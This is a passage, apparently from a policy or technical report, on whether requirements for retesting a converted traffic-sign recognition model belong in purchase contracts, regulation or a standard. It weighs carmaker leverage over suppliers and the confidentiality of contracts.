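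A purchase contract takes effect soonest and can contain details that don't belong in a public document, such as access to the weights, deadlines for fixes and who pays for a retest. A large carmaker can impose these terms on the recogniser's supplier, but a small one may be unable to get the developer of the assistant's language model to accept them. Contracts are also usually confidential, so carmakers can't easily learn from each other's clauses.

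The duty to test the converted model, from the rewritten ETSI clause, would go into regulation. The 773 pictures, the 59 passes and the method for counting new errors would go into a standard, and the priority sign types and delivery dates would go into the contract. Until the regulation and the standard exist, an integrator can put the whole clause into its next purchase contract.
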